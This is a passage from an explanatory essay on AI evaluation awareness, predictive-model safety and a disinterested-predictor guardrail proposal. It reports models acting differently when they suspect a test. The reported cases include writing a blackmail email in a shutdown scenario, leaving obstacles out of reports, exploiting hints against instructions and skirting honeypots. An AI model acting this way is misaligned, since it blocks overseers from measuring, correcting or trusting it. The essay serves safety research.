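where f is an interpretation, such as "safety test" or "puzzle". The mix of interpretations may be very different in tests and in use. Here is an invented example with two models that differ only in how they behave when they think a situation is real.

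| What the model thinks | Share of tests | Share of real use | Model A misbehaves | Model B misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a safety test | 40% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| It is a puzzle | 40% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| It is real | 20% | 95% | 2% | 40% |
| **Overall, in tests** | | | **22%** | **30%** |
| **Overall, in real use** | | | **4%** | **41%** |

The tests make model A look worse than it is and model B look better, and the two scores are fairly close. A tester would like to count only the runs in which the model believed the scenario was real, but those runs are hard to identify. The Google DeepMind team did not assume the model was unaware in runs with few signs of awareness, because many of them contained faint hints of suspicion.

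### Awareness in OpenAI's models

Developers publish the results of a model's safety tests in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, whose card appeared in September. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reproduces the card's main findings with comments.

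Mowshowitz thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, partly because he expects tests to become more misleading. That is plausible if these models behave better when they know they are being tested, but Gemini shows that this knowledge can also make a model behave worse.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. One of the tests was a *honeypot*, a scenario that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a set called ExploitGym and put a second "flag", the string that a solver has to find, in the software surrounding the test. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that results like these cannot rule out a model that is only pretending to be aligned. A model that recognised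 the honeypot could leave the second flag alone whatever its aims were.

It is hard to measure how often a model recognises a test. OpenAI looks for "verbalized metagaming", in which the model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. This misses any awareness that the model does not write down. Testers can also show a model two transcripts and ask which comes from a test, but *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* treats the result as an upper bound that may be far too high. A model can spot a test much more easily when told that one of two transcripts is a test than it can during ordinary work.

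Suppose a model mentions being tested in 20% of test runs and picks the right transcript out of two 80% of the time. If it guesses whenever it can't tell, it can tell in 60% of cases and guesses correctly in half of the other 40%. The model is then probably aware of being tested in between 20% and 60% of ordinary test runs, which is too wide a range for correcting a test score.

*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that models' awareness of being tested, measured from their internal activations, increases with model size according to a power law, so each doubling in size multiplies it by about the same factor. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's awareness of being tested.

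### Awareness and intent

A model can know what its testers want without planning to deceive them, just as a student can know which answers an examiner likes and give them out of habit. *Demand characteristics* similarly distinguishes between knowing that a training signal exists and being driven to pursue it.

Good evidence shows that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. In the discussion *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes an experiment in which a model behaved covertly more often after its reasoning about being evaluated was removed. Anthropic found something similar when it altered the activations of a Claude Opus model so that the model mentioned tests less often, although such alterations can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, also steered models towards or away from awareness. They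 say that an aware model may try harder to pass the test, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake.

None of this establishes why a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. It might be hiding a hostile aim, or it might have learned to please graders. Suppose 1% of models are hostile, and that all hostile models and 80% of harmless ones recognise tests. Finding that a model recognises tests then raises the probability that it is hostile from 1% to only about 1.25%. The source of the awareness doesn't show whether a model is hostile either. According to the same discussion, the awareness came mostly from alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more from capability training in an earlier model. Either kind of training could produce it without a hostile plan, but a model with such a plan could use awareness from any source.

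Anthropic's Claude Fable has called its situation a simulation before acting unethically. If it believed that nothing in a simulation mattered, it should have been willing to do many other bad things too. But in a version of a simulated vending business where insurance fraud was possible, it never committed any. Its claim to be in a simulation may therefore be partly an excuse for things it was already inclined to do.

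There is also some evidence that developers can change how a model behaves when it knows it is being tested, even if they can't stop it from knowing. In one experiment, researchers trained a model not to break rules covertly. It became less likely to argue that it could break them because it was in a simulation, even as it became more aware of alignment tests.

### Models that predict themselves

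Another account, from 2026, explains Gemini's mixed behaviour without assuming the model has a hidden aim. It treats a language model as a *self-predictor*, which infers what kind of world it is in and then produces whatever fits best. Blackmail fits very well in a story where an AI learns of an executive's affair minutes before he is due to delete the AI, so the model may write the blackmail email even after noticing that the story is a safety test. By contrast, a model with a stable desire to survive, or to look good, should keep that desire whatever scenario it thinks it is in.

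This account defines actions and goals without any reward function. An action is a statement a that becomes more likely to be true if the system believes it:

$$P(a \mid \text{the system believes } a) > P(a)$$

The belief "I will pick up the glass" is an action, unlike "The sun will rise", because the system carries it out with its arm or whatever else it acts with. A goal is an outcome that the system expects and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". On this view, acting is a kind of self-fulfilling forecast, like the newspaper's forecast of a bank run.

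The definitions need more work. The formula doesn't separate actions from their consequences, because believing "I will be hydrated" also makes hydration more likely. Long-term goals are a problem too, since most Olympic champions probably didn't expect a medal when they started training. The account's tentative answer is a strong bias towards one belief, which makes other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, adjust to fit it.

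In one experiment, an AI assistant had to choose between taking a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the prompt's description of the assistant's identity affected its choices about as much as changing its goal did. This gives the account some support, but an agent that really pursued goals might also act differently if it had a different idea of what it was.

A bigger weakness is that almost any behaviour can look like the most coherent continuation in hindsight. A rival explanation, which is easier to test, is that reinforcement learning on difficult problems may give models such a strong habit of looking for a clever solution that it overrides signs of an ethical test. If so, models should mistake alignment tests for puzzles more often as this training goes on. In one experiment that fits this explanation, a model at the end of such training still sometimes exploited a hint, despite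 increasingly emphatic instructions not to.

The two explanations imply that developers should worry about different situations in real use. If Gemini has a puzzle-solving habit, the risky situations are those that resemble puzzles, such as being given a target that nobody can meet honestly. If it is a self-predictor, the risky situations are those that resemble stories in which an AI turns on its owners.

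### Asking a predictor what a hostile AI would do

If a language model predicts text, a developer might use it to predict a hostile AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines the dangers of using predictors for advanced work, including accidentally predicting such an AI.

One analogy compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process by which events in the world become text in the training data. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has recorded, infers what kind of world would have produced them, and predicts what the camera would record next. Developers can specify only what the camera records, not the facts behind it. If a camera in a vault shows a diamond, the diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen showing it in front of the lens.

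One of these hidden facts is who wrote the text. Suppose a developer asks for an outstanding research paper from ten years in the future. The model predicts that AI systems will write 10% of papers by then, and that an AI's paper is 20 times as likely as a human's to be this good. The odds that the author is an AI are then 1/9 × 20, a probability of 69%. If the model also predicts that some future AI systems will be malign, it may write what one of them would write, even though the developer never mentioned AI. Asking for better work makes this more likely. Hubinger and colleagues compare relying on such output to trusting a person who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

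Their main remedy is to set up the prompt, or further training, so that the model predicts humans. In the example, the developer could add a human author's name. If every human paper carries one but only 20% of AI papers do, the probability of an AI author falls from 69% to 31%. It doesn't fall to zero because an AI-written paper can also carry a human name, and Hubinger and colleagues note that even details such as a web address could be false. If the model reasons in several steps, the developer has to take the same care at each one, because they have to trust whichever reasoner the model is imitating.

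The approach also assumes that the model makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't distort one to make later ones easier. Hubinger and colleagues think this objective is simple enough to train into a model relatively easily. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that whether a model learns it depends on how developers select models. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after developers have tuned it on human ratings.

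Asking a model directly what a hostile AI would do raises the same difficulty. The model may repeat clichés from stories about hostile AIs, or it may answer as a hostile AI would, and that answer could be an attempt to mislead the developer. A narrow question is probably safer than a request for a plan or advice. For example, a developer could ask for the probability that a system will request access to the payroll by Friday. The answer is a single number, which leaves less room for manipulation, and the developer can compare it on Saturday with what the system did.

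### Whether modelling predators makes a predator

To predict a swindler, a model has to work out what the victim believes, what the swindler wants and which lie would work. It would need the same skills to swindle someone itself. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a model only for estimating what an attacker knew also made it better at fooling the attacker, although the prompt gave it the goal of deceiving.

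Evaluation awareness may come from the same skills that a model uses to understand adversaries. Developers train an assistant to meet people's expectations, so it has to learn what people, including testers, expect of it. Training a model to understand adversaries better may therefore also make it harder to test.

One argument for doing so anyway is that it would help defenders more than attackers. An attacker has to keep up a deception and adapt it to the victim, while a defender only has to recognise hostile intent, perhaps by spotting a pattern, and can then end the conversation or warn others. Its proponents acknowledge that the argument needs testing.

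The balance depends heavily on how often attackers can try again. If a defender recognises 95% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance that at least one goes unrecognised. If the first recognised attempt triggers a warning that stops the rest, the chance is 5%. False alarms matter too. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is hostile and the defender wrongly suspects 1% of harmless ones, only about 9% of its alarms will be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only means asking for a second signature, but not if it means cutting off a customer.

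The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. In Go, attackers needed far less computing power than the programs they beat, but they could practise as long as they liked against a fixed opponent. In other experiments, GPT-4 could become more persuasive by tailoring its arguments to details such as a person's age or politics, but the results don't show that it gained this advantage by understanding what the person believed.

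Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a different worry in 2025: warnings about AI could be self-fulfilling. Training data contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people and seize power. A model that learns from them that AIs behave this way, and also learns that it is an AI, may start to behave the same way.

A model can learn about a kind of behaviour without adopting it. Its training data describes murderers too, and developers can still train it to play a helpful character. The worry is strongest where that training doesn't cover a situation and the model falls back on what it has read about AIs. Removing descriptions of hostile AIs from the data might help, but it would also remove much of what the model could use to recognise one. Developers would want a model that learns what a hostile AI does without taking it as a description of itself.

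### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train a predictor they call disinterested because nothing in its training gives it a stake in the effects of its predictions.

The proposal starts with a processing step that labels most text in the data as something that somebody said. For example, "AIs will seize power" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that AIs will seize power", which is a fact about the author. During training, the predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true, because the truth of a claim often helps explain why people make it. Developers can then ask how likely a statement is to be true, instead of what a person would write next.

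The predictor's answer to a question y in context x, written Q(y | x), should approximate

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

where P₀ is the probability assigned before seeing any data and D_n is the labelled dataset. For Bengio and colleagues, an honest predictor is one whose answers depend only on these inputs, and not on what the answers might achieve. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

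Training must also be *consequence-invariant*. The predictor may forecast what will happen if someone publishes its answer, but training never rewards or penalises it for what then happens. Developers may not even choose between versions of the predictor by comparing how many errors each makes in real use, which rules out the kind of selection that favoured false forecasts in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

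Finally, a surrounding program uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold. The danger is that the predictor might underestimate the harm in exactly the cases that matter. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor at any step t of training satisfies

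$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

This bound comes from sorting all possible predictors into bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training favours some predictors over others. C_bad caps the factor by which training can increase the share in any band. After training, the share in each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the average over all the bands.

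The bound follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the safety case depends on whether the two quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. Suppose a harm requires 20 of them, and each occurs independently in a tenth of the predictors in every band. The dangerous share is then 10⁻²⁰, and even a trillionfold increase during training would raise it to only one in 100 million. But if a single flaw causes all 20 underestimates, the dangerous share is one tenth, and a tenfold increase would be enough to raise the bound to 1, which rules out nothing.

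A neural network could well have such a flaw, since it may use the same internal concept of harm to answer every question. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training favours harmful flaws, because training never rewards their consequences. This argument is a reason to expect C_bad to be small, but it doesn't measure C_bad in a real system. They also list the requirements for the labelling step, but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

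The proposal can handle some forecasts that change what they predict. In the bank example, the surrounding program could choose the lowest self-consistent forecast under an explicit safety rule that people can inspect. If an adversary waits for the forecast and does the opposite, the program can only publish a forecast that is approximately as close to true as possible.

The theorem measures danger by P_n, the best estimate from the available data, rather than by the actual danger, so it does not guarantee that the predictor will foresee an adversary. If the data contain no sign of a new kind of attack, P_n will underestimate the danger, and so will an honest predictor. The theorem also does not cover questions that an adversary has designed to mislead the predictor, or systems in which several predictors interact.

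It doesn't cover what people build with the predictor either. Someone could write a program that uses the predictor to find which of a thousand messages is most likely to persuade a particular person to hand over money, and then sends that message. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the program as a whole would behave like a predator, and a more accurate predictor would make it more effective.
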